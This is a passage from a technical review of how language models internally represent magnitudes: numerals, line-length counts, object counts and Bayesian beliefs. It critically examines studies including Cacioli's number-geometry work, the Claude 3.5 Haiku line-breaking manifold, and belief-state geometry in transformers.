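The registered prediction was that this quantity would fall as numbers grow. For numbers, it fell significantly at 31 of 33 layers in Llama, did not fall reliably in Mistral, and fell at none of the 29 layers in Qwen. It fell in both Llama and Mistral for durations, but in neither for lengths. Cacioli reports that the prediction was unsupported overall.

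The index does not account for noise, so it describes spacing rather than precision. It also falls as the distance between neighbours grows, even though, for a given amount of noise, a larger distance makes them easier to tell apart. If Cacioli had used consecutive whole numbers, a logarithmic code would have made the index rise.

The prediction changes again because the numbers in the experiment were not consecutive. They ran from 1 to 10 in steps of one, then mostly in tens up to 100, and finally in steps of up to 300. On an evenly spaced scale, the index would fall steeply over this list, from 1 for the step between 1 and 2 to 1/300 for the step between 700 and 1,000. On a perfectly logarithmic scale, the index would show no consistent trend, and its rank correlation with magnitude would be only −0.09. The lack of a gradient in Mistral and Qwen is therefore what logarithmic spacing predicts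 for this list, and Llama's gradient is the result that needs an explanation.

Cacioli also divided each distance by the corresponding step in log n. The adjusted index was almost flat in all models, with exponents between 0.002 and 0.048. This is consistent with logarithmic spacing, but it adds little to the evidence from the distance tables. Cacioli labels this analysis exploratory because it was not part of the registered test.

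### How hidden states vary between sentences

Cacioli's *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* measures the noise part of the definition. It reuses the hidden states of the 26 numbers, each placed in five sentences, and calculates the spread of each number's five states around their average. Cacioli fitted a power law, spread ∝ n^α, at each of 16 layers in two versions of Llama-3-8B and in Mistral-7B.

The test concerns scalar variability, the tendency of people's and animals' errors in judging magnitudes to grow in proportion to the magnitude. For example, someone who is typically off by 2 when estimating 10 is typically off by 20 when estimating 100. Cacioli predicted that spread in the hidden states would grow with magnitude, and took an exponent of α = 1 as the sign of scalar variability. The table gives the average exponents.

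| Measure of spread | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spread | −0.031 | −0.046 | −0.042 |
| Total spread, sentence effects removed | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.007 |
| Spread along the magnitude axis | −0.085 | −0.189 | −0.210 |

Every exponent is negative, so spread shrinks as the numbers grow. From 1 to 1,000, total spread in instruction-tuned Llama falls by about a quarter, and spread along the magnitude axis (the first principal component of the 26 averages) by almost three quarters. For the middle row, Cacioli subtracted each sentence's average effect across all the numbers, which leaves a decline of 3 to 6 percent. Cacioli concludes that transformers share the logarithmic geometry of biological magnitude systems but lack their noise, and suggests that scalar variability may require the metabolic limits of a brain.

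That conclusion depends on comparing an exponent in the hidden states with a law about errors in the number itself. Cacioli does not convert one into the other, and the conversion reverses much of the result. An error in the number equals the spread divided by the slope of the scale. On a logarithmic axis the slope is a/s, so

error in s ≈ spread × s / a

A constant spread on a logarithmic axis gives an error proportional to s, which is scalar variability. The observed exponent of −0.19 gives an error that grows as s^0.81. The table compares the possibilities for an observer whose typical error is 2 at s = 10.

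| Spacing | Spread in the hidden state | Error in the number | Typical error at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | proportional to s | proportional to s | 200 |
| Logarithmic | constant | proportional to s | 200 |
| Logarithmic | s^−0.19, as in Llama | s^0.81 | 84 |
| Logarithmic | proportional to s, as predicted | s² | 20,000 |

The last row describes an observer who sees 1,000 and is typically wrong by 20,000, which no theory of biological magnitude predicts. An exponent of 1 is the right prediction only if numbers are evenly spaced, and Cacioli's distance tables show that they are not. Predicting an exponent of 1 on a logarithmic axis counts the compression twice.

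On this reading, scalar variability predicts an exponent of 0. The exponents for total spread are close to 0, and nearly 0 once Cacioli removes the sentence effects. Along the magnitude axis, Llama departs from scalar variability because relative error shrinks as numbers grow, from 20 percent at 10 to about 8 percent at 1,000 in the example. This departure is modest compared with the one in the paper's title. The conversion assumes that the first principal component is close to logarithmic. Cacioli checked this only by requiring a correlation above .80 with log n.

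The evidence for a negative exponent is also weaker than Cacioli suggests. Cacioli argues that the probability of all 48 exponents (16 layers in each of three models) being negative by chance is below 10⁻¹⁴. This calculation assumes that the 48 results are independent. They are not, because each layer passes most of its content to the next, all three models were given the same five sentences, and one model is a fine-tuned version of another.

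Spread also increases with how often a number occurs in text, with an average rank correlation of .84. Cacioli suggests that frequent numbers appear in more varied settings during training, which makes their hidden states more sensitive to context. This is plausible, but smaller numbers are also more frequent, and the paper does not control for size or measure how varied the settings are.

### Efficient coding and the frequency of numbers

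Theories of efficient coding assume that a system with limited resources should represent common values more precisely than rare ones, which would explain why precision might follow frequency. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2016) works this out for a population of N noisy neurons, each responding to a range of values, with a fixed total firing rate.

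Let p(s) be the frequency of a stimulus and d(s) the density of neurons that respond to it. With the firing rate held even, Fisher information is proportional to d(s)². Maximising the information that the population transmits then comes down to maximising the average of log d(s), weighted by p(s), while the densities add up to N. An extra neuron adds p(s)/d(s) to this average, and at the best allocation that gain is the same everywhere. Hence

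d(s) = N × p(s)

threshold ∝ 1 / p(s)

The theory predicts that a stimulus that is twice as common gets twice as many neurons and has half the discrimination threshold. Ganguli and Simoncelli compared the theory with published data on two properties of sounds and three properties of images. It predicted the shape of people's thresholds well for four of them. For the fifth, the speed of moving images, how often each speed occurs in nature is hard to measure, so they inferred the frequencies from the thresholds.

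If frequency falls as 1/s, the threshold is proportional to s, which is Weber's law. If the noise is also constant, the slope of the scale must be proportional to p(s), and therefore to 1/s, which makes the scale logarithmic. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of whole numbers up to 1,000 in web text and found that their frequency falls with an exponent of 0.77, whereas 1/s requires an exponent of 1. Cacioli considers this close enough to 1/n and states that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic compression.

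More specifically, the theory predicts a slope proportional to s^−0.77, which implies a power-law scale with an exponent of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23, but Cacioli's fits to the hidden states gave an exponent of 0.01. The table shows the distance between 1 and 10, and between 100 and 1,000, on each scale.

| Frequency of n | Predicted scale | From 1 to 10 | From 100 to 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^−0.5 | n^0.5 | 2.16 | 21.6 | 10 |
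| n^−0.77 (measured in text) | n^0.23 | 0.70 | 2.01 | 2.9 |
| n^−0.99 | n^0.01 (fitted to hidden states) | 0.0233 | 0.0244 | 1.05 |
| n^−1 | log n | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1 |
| n^−1.5 | −n^−0.5 | 0.68 | 0.068 | 0.1 |

The measured frequencies predict that the step from 100 to 1,000 should be almost three times as long as the step from 1 to 10. In the fitted scale it is only 5 percent longer. Over the range that Cacioli treats as approximately logarithmic, the ratio varies a hundredfold. The models therefore compress numbers more than this version of efficient coding predicts. (The fitted value of 0.01 also deserves some caution. Finding the same figure in three different models would be unsurprising if the fitting procedure did not allow anything lower, though Cacioli mentions no such limit.)

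The prediction also depends on the system's goal. *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2012) derives the best code for a family of goals. A population that minimises its average squared threshold, instead of maximising information, should have thresholds proportional to p^(−1/4). With the frequencies measured in text, that goal gives a nearly even scale, with an exponent of 0.81. Other goals in the family would give 0.01. The theory therefore makes a specific prediction only once the goal is fixed, and nobody has shown that predicting the next token amounts to maximising information about a number's size.

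Efficient coding predicts the ratio of slope to noise, and the calculation above assumed constant noise. If the spread between sentences counts as noise, precision along Llama's magnitude axis falls as s^−0.81, close to the −0.77 predicted from number frequencies. Mistral's exponent is −0.79. Cacioli doesn't discuss this agreement, and it may be a coincidence. The base version of Llama gives −0.92, even though the model learns most of its information about number frequencies before instruction tuning. Counting the total spread as noise gives −0.95 to −0.97, or −0.99 after the correction for sentences.

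Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory starts from limits on the number of neurons and how much they fire, and Cacioli treats the absence of such limits in transformers as a natural experiment. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, offer another explanation for greater sensitivity to common features. People notice small tilts away from horizontal more easily than small tilts away from a diagonal, and horizontal edges are more common than diagonal ones. Benjamin and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects have sensitivities that also match the statistics of images. They proved that learning by gradient descent favours common features even when coding resources are otherwise unconstrained. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) cautions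 that how general and lasting such codes are depends heavily on the network's structure.

For numbers in language models, the link between frequency and spacing is still only a correlation. A direct test, which Cacioli names as the missing step, would be to train models on text with altered number frequencies and check whether the spacing changes to match.

### Extra separation where numbers gain a digit

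Cacioli's study of categorical perception found a jump between 9 and 10 in all six models it tested, which a smooth theory based on frequency would not predict. The term "categorical perception" comes from research on speech, where people tell two sounds apart more easily if the sounds belong to different categories, such as "b" and "p", than if they are equally different members of one category.

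Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain why a network trained to classify should develop this property. When the noise is low, the information about the category that a code loses is approximately

loss ≈ ½ × average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

F_cat measures how quickly the category probabilities change with the stimulus x, and F_code is the Fisher information of the network's responses. A good code keeps the ratio F_cat/F_code small, so it needs high precision near a category boundary, where F_cat is large. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained networks on handwritten digits, then showed them a series of images that changed gradually from a 4 to a 9. After training, Fisher information peaked where the network's classification switched. The cosine distance between responses to neighbouring images followed a similar curve, which supports using distance as a substitute for Fisher information when the noise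 is simple and its form is known.

In language models, Cacioli divided the distance between the hidden states of 9 and 10 by the average distance between other neighbouring numbers from 4 to 20. The ratio ranged from 1.42 in Phi-3.5-mini to 2.29 in Mistral-7B. Logarithmic spacing alone would give about 1.05. At 15, where no digit is added, the ratios were between 0.92 and 1.07. Depending on the model, whether two numbers lay on opposite sides of 10 explained 5 to 27 percent of the variance in the distances, in addition to what the logarithm explained.

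The jump seems to come from how the numbers are written. Temperatures showed no comparable jump between "cold" and "hot", although that boundary is vague. Cacioli also replaced the numbers with invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket". When a preamble gave the words an order, adding a boundary to the distance model raised its rank correlation by only 0.004 to 0.017, compared with 0.023 to 0.087 for numerals. Most of the models could not identify whether a number had one digit or two when asked. Only Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B switched their answers at or near 10.

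Greater separation should make numbers on opposite sides of 10 easier to compare, but the comparison task was too easy for accuracy to show this. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen all got at least 99.9 percent of the pairs right. The same version of Mistral had scored 50 percent on digit pairs in Cacioli's earlier study, so this result is further evidence that the form of the question caused the earlier failure. Cacioli therefore measured the gap between the logits of the two answers. For pairs with the same ratio, the gap was larger when the pair straddled 10. In Llama, it averaged 8.39 across the boundary and 7.77 within a category. The effect was significant in five of the six models, but not for the closest pairs, where a gain in precision should matter most.

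Cacioli describes the wide step from 9 to 10 both as a dip in precision, following the inverted index, and as a sign of a peak in Fisher information. Only the second description fits the usual definition. The study shows a local increase in separation, which would raise precision if the noise stayed the same, but Cacioli did not measure the spread between sentences at that point. The theory also applies to networks that learn to sort stimuli into the categories in question, and nobody trained these models specifically to sort numbers by digit count.

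## Counts that are never written as numerals

The extra gap between 9 and 10 seems to come from notation, which can affect any experiment with written numbers. A count that the network has to work out from its input avoids this problem. For example, when a line of text is 42 characters long, no token contains the digits of 42, and the input doesn't gain a digit between the ninth character and the tenth. If the network represents line length in an orderly way, that order can't come from how numbers are written.

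Some other explanations remain. A network might track tokens instead of characters, since longer lines usually have more tokens. Every line that reaches 60 characters has already passed 20, so small counts are also more common than large ones, just as small numerals are.

### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from their employer Anthropic, does this. The model needs the number of characters on the current line, the maximum width and the length of the next word, none of which is written in the text. In the main example, lines wrap at 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including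 the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct prediction is a line break.

The researchers stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

The study examined the model's hidden states with a sparse dictionary, a separate network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions chosen from ten million. Each direction is called a feature, and its activation is how much it contributes to the sum. Ten features varied smoothly with the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Features for larger counts covered wider ranges.

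A feature's tuning curve plots its average activation against the count. Neuroscientists draw the same kind of curve for place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

Tuning curves show something that probes miss. A linear probe on Haiku's hidden states after layer 1 explained 98.5 percent of the variance in character count, which might suggest a single axis for length. But hill-shaped tuning curves can produce an equally good fit. Suppose that features peak at 20, 40, 60 and so on, and that each activation falls in a straight line to zero at the neighbouring peaks. At 45 characters, the feature for 40 has an activation of 0.75 and the feature for 60 has 0.25. A probe that weights each feature by its peak gives

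0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 45

The probe predicts every count between the first and last peaks exactly, although no feature grows steadily with length. Only the tuning curves show which counts each feature responds to and how sharply.

A probe also detects only what the experimenter thinks to look for. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first studied line breaking with probes and patching alone. They later realised they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

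Tuning curves also have a weakness, because they depend on the dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that a dictionary can represent a curve with a small group of features that span all of it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. Real dictionaries mix the two, dividing some stretches too finely and covering others several times.

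In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar tuning curves, apart from a few features that split by line width. A classifier with one output for each count from 1 to 150 also responded over wider ranges at larger counts, so the widening is not an artefact of one dictionary. This suggests a compressed scale. Weber's law would require the ranges to widen in proportion to the count, but Gurnee and colleagues say only that they widen slowly.

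### Why the code is curved

The researchers also averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance. The counts form a twisting curve in these six dimensions. Plotted in the first three components, the curve looks roughly like a helix, somewhat like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numerals. Gurnee and colleagues call the curve a manifold, meaning that a single number is enough to specify a position on it, even though the curve bends through six dimensions.

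The bends help separate neighbouring counts. The model repeatedly rescales its hidden states to a standard size, so it can't keep 150 counts apart by placing each one further out along a line. The table compares three ways of fitting 150 counts within a distance of 1 from the origin.

| Arrangement | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle that turns once | 0.042 |
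| Two equal circles, one turning once and one five times | 0.151 |

With two circles, neighbours are about eleven times as far apart as on the line, so with the same noise a decoder could detect a difference one eleventh as large.

The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In the two-circle code, counts 15 apart have a cosine similarity of −0.10, but counts 30 apart have a similarity of 0.65, because the faster circle has completed a full turn. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in the average hidden states, the classifier weights and the features. They show that ringing appears when vectors that should resemble only their close neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions.

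Curves like these can also come from the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) considers words on a scale, such as calendar years, and assumes that how often two of them occur together depends only on how far apart they are on the scale. Under this assumption, their embeddings follow sine and cosine waves, and a linear probe can still recover the year from them. The derivation doesn't directly cover character counts, which don't appear as words in the text.

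Haiku estimates the number of characters since the last line break using attention heads, the components that copy information between positions. They multiply the number of tokens since the break by an average length of about four characters, then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The output of each head in the first layer follows an almost straight line, and the sum of these outputs follows a curve. Five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

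### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores the width of each earlier line at the line break that ends it. To compare that width with the current count, an attention head turns the current hidden state into a query and the earlier hidden states into keys, then copies information from the positions whose keys best match the query. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the two curves so that a count matches a slightly larger width. If both quantities lay on one circle of period T, the match between count i and width k would be

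match = cos(2π(i + ε − k)/T)

where ε is the rotation in characters. The match is strongest when k − i = ε, which means that ε characters are left, whatever the width of the line. On a straight scale, the match would be the product of i and k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues checked this with classifier directions for count and width. In the ordinary hidden states, these directions had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they were most similar when count and width were equal. Inside a boundary head, the maximum was close to 1 and occurred where the count was slightly below the width. One boundary head alone would confuse 5 characters left with 17, but several heads with different rotations together cover the whole range.

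The last step compares the room left with the next word. Late in the model, the two lengths lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Ignoring some moderate curvature, the hidden state is roughly

h = i × u + j × v

where i is now the number of characters left, j is the length of the next word, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. The projection of h onto v − u is j − i, so the line should break when this is positive. If both lengths added to the same axis, a three-letter word with eight characters left would look the same as an eight-letter word with three left. On real text, a flat boundary in three dimensions gave a higher score to a true line break than to another position 91 percent of the time. The researchers expect that words of several tokens require some additional mechanism.

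### Interventions and illusions

Deleting the directions of the counting curve from one early layer strongly affected the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues compared this with deleting random directions. They also changed the apparent length of the line in the "aluminum" example:

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

Here μ(c) is the average hidden state for count c. This change was made at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers, and it affected whether the model broke the line even when restricted to the curve's six dimensions. Similar edits to the two-dimensional code for the number of characters remaining also worked.

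The researchers then used the mechanism to predict an error. In files that record code changes, some of the counting heads attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break, because the relevant line may start after the marker. If "@@" has the same effect in ordinary prose, it should disrupt the count. The researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length. This disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 without the marker. The heads also attended to the marker, as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues call such inputs visual illusions, after drawings that make equal lines look unequal.

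Because any odd insertion might confuse a model, researchers tried 180 two-character sequences. A line break remained the most likely prediction with most of them. The few that strongly disrupted this prediction were mainly code symbols or delimiters, and the disruption was greater when the counting heads attended more to the sequence.

Code symbols might also suggest that the passage is not wrapped prose, which would make a line break less likely without affecting the count. This is less plausible as the whole explanation because, when the model compared two lines directly, the marker changed which one it picked as shorter, regardless of the order of the options. When the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model picked the other line as shorter, as it would if it counted from the marker.

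### Reproductions on open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same code in several families of open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, linear probes explained 79 to 87 percent of the variance in character count. The average hidden states formed a smooth curve, and three dimensions captured 94 to 97 percent of its variance. Llama and Gemma also had features with hill-shaped tuning curves.

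The code was clearest in layers 5 to 11 of these models, whereas Haiku already had a good one after layer 1. It was weak in GPT-2, which also rarely predicted line breaks correctly. Model size does not explain GPT-2's poor results, because its largest version got 20 percent of the breaks right and the much smaller Pythia-410m got 64 percent. The researchers suspect differences in training data.

All of this text wrapped at 150 characters, so each count also determined the number of characters left on the line. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a code for one from a code for the other. In the three strong models, the curve turned about once every 155 characters. The T-Tech researchers present this as a match with the line width, but it may reflect the range of counts they analysed.

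Unlike Sinii and Balagansky's study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) intervened on the code, using Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the three main dimensions of the curve at layer 5 sharply increased line-breaking errors, while deleting three random dimensions had little effect.

They then tried to improve the model in two ways. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 4.6. Training it only to move its layer 5 hidden states onto a perfect helix, without feedback on its predictions, reduced the error to 7.3. But when they copied the improved helix coordinates from either version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The model depends on the helix, but most of the improvement came from changes outside it.

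Llama-3.1-70B uses a similar comparison in other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found three attention heads that track how much of a sentence remains when a prompt asks for a certain number of words. The same heads also track the remaining length when the model must infer the total from context. In one test, a prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and began a third. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the ends of the first two strings with states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end near the substituted length.

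They also compared these inferred lengths with lengths stated in prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence". The model's keys for the two kinds of length were similar enough to match, with a roughly constant conversion between words and characters. The positions and target lengths lay on aligned curves with ringing, as in Haiku.

### Counting objects in images

Work on number-tuned units in image networks is older. Fu and colleagues, who built the NumerosityVLM benchmark, cite a 2021 paper by Kim, Jang and others on a visual number sense in untrained networks. More recently, *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) describes a network trained to count, with units that respond most strongly to 2, 5 or 8 objects and less to neighbouring numbers. Newer studies test whether a vision-language model can turn such information into a number word.

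Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small network to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. The number of white stones varied, so the total number of stones was a poor cue. The network was also trained to count up to 99 characters in text, but its training pictures had at most 49 black stones. On pictures, it named every count up to 49 correctly and none from 50 to 99, although it still counted text perfectly in that range.

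In another task, the network had to determine whether a picture and a list of characters contained the same number of items. Training again used at most 49 stones. From 50 to 99, the network was right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, although accuracy began to fall around the middle of that range. It could compare some quantities that it could not name. A rough estimate is enough for some comparisons, since it can distinguish 50 from 90 but not 75 from 76.

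Pang and colleagues argue that the network represents these quantities but cannot connect them to number words. Their probe provides weaker support than it seems to. It decides for each board position whether there is a black stone, and the researchers add up the results:

probed count = Σ probe(position)

This sum was correct even for 120 stones, but it shows only that the network registers each stone, because the addition happens outside it. Hiding one to three stones from the network's attention lowered its answer by exactly that number in nearly every case. This shows that the stones affect the count, but the test covered only the trained range.

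The failure to name large counts may also have a simpler cause. The network writes numbers digit by digit, and no picture in training had a two-digit answer that started with 5 or higher. Its wrong answers clustered at 49, 5, 6 and an empty reply. The network might produce 5 and 6, which Pang and colleagues call hallucinations, by writing the correct first digit of 57 or 63 and then stopping. Its training answers for text included numbers such as 57 and 63, but for pictures, every answer that began with 5 or 6 was a single digit. If so, the failure comes partly from how the network learned to write its answers for pictures, rather than from a missing link between pictures and number words.

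They repeated parts of the study with Qwen3-VL-32B, a large open model, on smaller boards. Its accuracy began to fall above 5 stones and was near zero by 15, while the probe's sum was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did better in *NumerosityVLM*, from August 2026, where it chose each answer from twelve numbers. It answered 84 percent of the questions correctly on pictures with up to 100 objects, but the larger numbers were widely spaced (18, 29, 46, 74 and 100), so a model can choose 46 over 29 and 74 without counting to 46.

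The benchmark contains 10,800 artificial images of apples, butterflies, human figures or simpler shapes. Fu and colleagues tested seven open models, which scored between 16 and 84 percent. The four best averaged 95 percent for 1 to 4 objects, 86 percent for 5 to 18 and 52 percent for 29 to 100. Weber's law does not predict the drop from 86 to 52 percent, because the ratios between neighbouring options are similar in those two ranges. An observer with constant noise on a logarithmic scale who scored 86 percent on the middle range would score about 89 percent on the highest. All seven models underestimated counts above 50.

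Some images controlled for cues other than number. In one condition, the total area of the objects stayed fixed, and accuracy rose slightly in the four best models and from 20 to 32 percent in the other three. This rules out total area as the only cue, but it also makes each object shrink as the number grows, so the size of a single object is enough to work out the count.

The probes have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues could read the number of objects from early layers of the vision component in both strong and weak models. The strong models retained this information better in later layers of the language component, and the researchers conclude that the models differ mainly there. But they trained the probes on coloured dots of constant size, so the coloured area grew with the number of dots. The probes could therefore have succeeded on early layers that represent only how much of the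 image is coloured.

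## Probability in the hidden states

Probability is harder to look for inside a network than the length of a line of text or the number of stones on a Go board, partly because "the model's probability" can mean three different things. Suppose a prompt describes a series of coin flips. The model assigns a probability to "heads" as the next word. It may also assign probabilities to possible hidden causes of the flips, such as which of two coins someone is tossing. And it may estimate how likely a claim, such as "this coin is fair", is to be true. Researchers usually study this third kind of probability by prompting the model to state it in words or numbers. They can test the first two more strictly, because an experimenter who knows how the flips were generated can calculate the correct values.

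### Log-odds and the final hidden state

In its last step, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Each token t has a fixed list of weights u(t), and its logit is z · u(t), where z is the final hidden state after the model has rescaled it to a standard size. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z · u(t)) / Σ exp(z · u(s))

The sum runs over all tokens s. Taking the logarithm gives log P(t) = z · u(t) − C, where C is the logarithm of the sum. Since C depends on z in a complicated way, neither the probability nor its logarithm is a linear function of the hidden state. But C is the same for every token. As Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out, it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

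log P(heads) − log P(tails) = z · [u(heads) − u(tails)]

The log-odds of two answers are therefore exactly linear in the final hidden state. Moving the hidden state a fixed distance along u(heads) − u(tails) always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. If the two probabilities sum to 1, adding 1 to the log-odds three times raises the probability of "heads" from 0.50 to 0.73, then to 0.88, then to 0.95.

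This holds for any model with a standard softmax output, even an untrained one, so it is not evidence that a model handles probability well. It holds only for answers that are a single token. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, and the word's probability is then the product of two probabilities computed at different positions.

The rescaling also affects the log-odds. Suppose a hidden state, before rescaling, extends 3 units along the direction that separates the answers and 4 units at right angles to it. Its length is 5, and the log-odds are proportional to 3/5 = 0.60. If a push lengthens the perpendicular part from 4 to 6, the length becomes 6.7 and the ratio falls to 0.45. The log-odds shrink by a quarter, although the part along the direction is still 3 units.

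Log-odds are also convenient because anyone can compute them for a closed model whose interface provides log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues did this for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces don't provide them.

### Belief and prediction with two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. The first coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. After heads, heads, tails, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the second coin:

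(0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.70

The equal starting chances cancel. The probability that the next flip lands heads is an average over the two coins:

0.70 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.58

A model that predicted this sequence perfectly would give "heads" a probability of 0.58. The belief of 0.70 would not appear in its output.

Bayes' rule becomes a simple sum when one writes it in log-odds:

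new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(flip | second coin) / P(flip | first coin)]

Each head adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and each tail subtracts the same amount.

| Flips so far | Log-odds of the second coin | Belief in the second coin | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| heads, heads | 1.69 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

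The softmax formula guarantees a straight axis in the hidden state only for the log-odds of the next flip, not for the belief. From one head to two, the log-odds of the next flip rise by only about three quarters, from 0.32 to 0.57, while the log-odds of the second coin double. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a network represents the belief linearly, or at all.

### Beliefs in transformers trained on a known process

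A model trained only to predict the next token still has a use for distinctions that don't affect its current prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the 0 could be either the fixed digit or the random one, so the next digit could be a fixed 1 or a fixed 0. The next digit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either sequence. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01", and is 0 only a quarter of the time if the observer saw "10". A model that discarded this difference would make worse predictions one step later.

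Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the tokens has a belief η, a list with one probability for each hidden state. After token x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = η T(x) / sum of the entries of η T(x)

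The matrix T(x) contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The main experiment used the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that follow from all possible token sequences form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief for every input sequence and fitted a linear regression to predict it from the transformer's own hidden state, a list of 64 numbers. The regression closely reproduced the fractal from the final layer's hidden states.

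A regression with 64 weights per output might produce this fractal by overfitting, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. A regression fitted on 20 percent of the data had a similar error on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

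However, Mess3 cannot show whether the hidden states encode beliefs or only next-token predictions. Each belief about its three states gives a different distribution over the three tokens, so a code for next-token probabilities would produce the same fractal. A second process emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. For this process, the regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, and succeeded only on the hidden states of all layers joined together. Shai and colleagues explain that the final layer is used only to predict the next token, so the network can drop other distinctions before reaching it.

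Distances between the beliefs recovered from this second network matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token distributions. This comparison is biased towards the beliefs because the regression was fitted to them. The regression's success is better evidence, although joining the layers also gave it several times as many coordinates to fit with. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the same task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the result was not inevitable.

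### Whether the network uses the belief directions

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformers use the directions that the regression found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the original Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They shifted the hidden state to represent a different belief and checked whether the next-token probabilities changed as Bayes' rule requires.

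The directions from ordinary regression read the belief with a mean squared error of 0.000095, but shifting the hidden state along them barely changed the output. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, had a larger reading error of 0.0040. But after interventions along its directions, the error in the network's predictions was 0.0020, compared with 0.214 for ordinary regression. A method trained directly on the results of interventions found directions fairly close to the ridge ones and almost perpendicular to the ordinary ones.

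The reason lies in the formula for the weight that a regression gives to each principal component of the hidden states:

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is 0 in ordinary regression. Suppose one component has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another is nearly constant, with a variance and covariance of 0.000001 each. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.1 and 1, so the nearly constant component gets ten times the weight of the other. If λ/n is 0.001, the weights are 0.1 and 0.001. Testing on new data may not reveal the problem, because the tiny covariance can be real and still play no part in the network's output. This experiment had no sampling error, because the data included every sequence of up to eight tokens.

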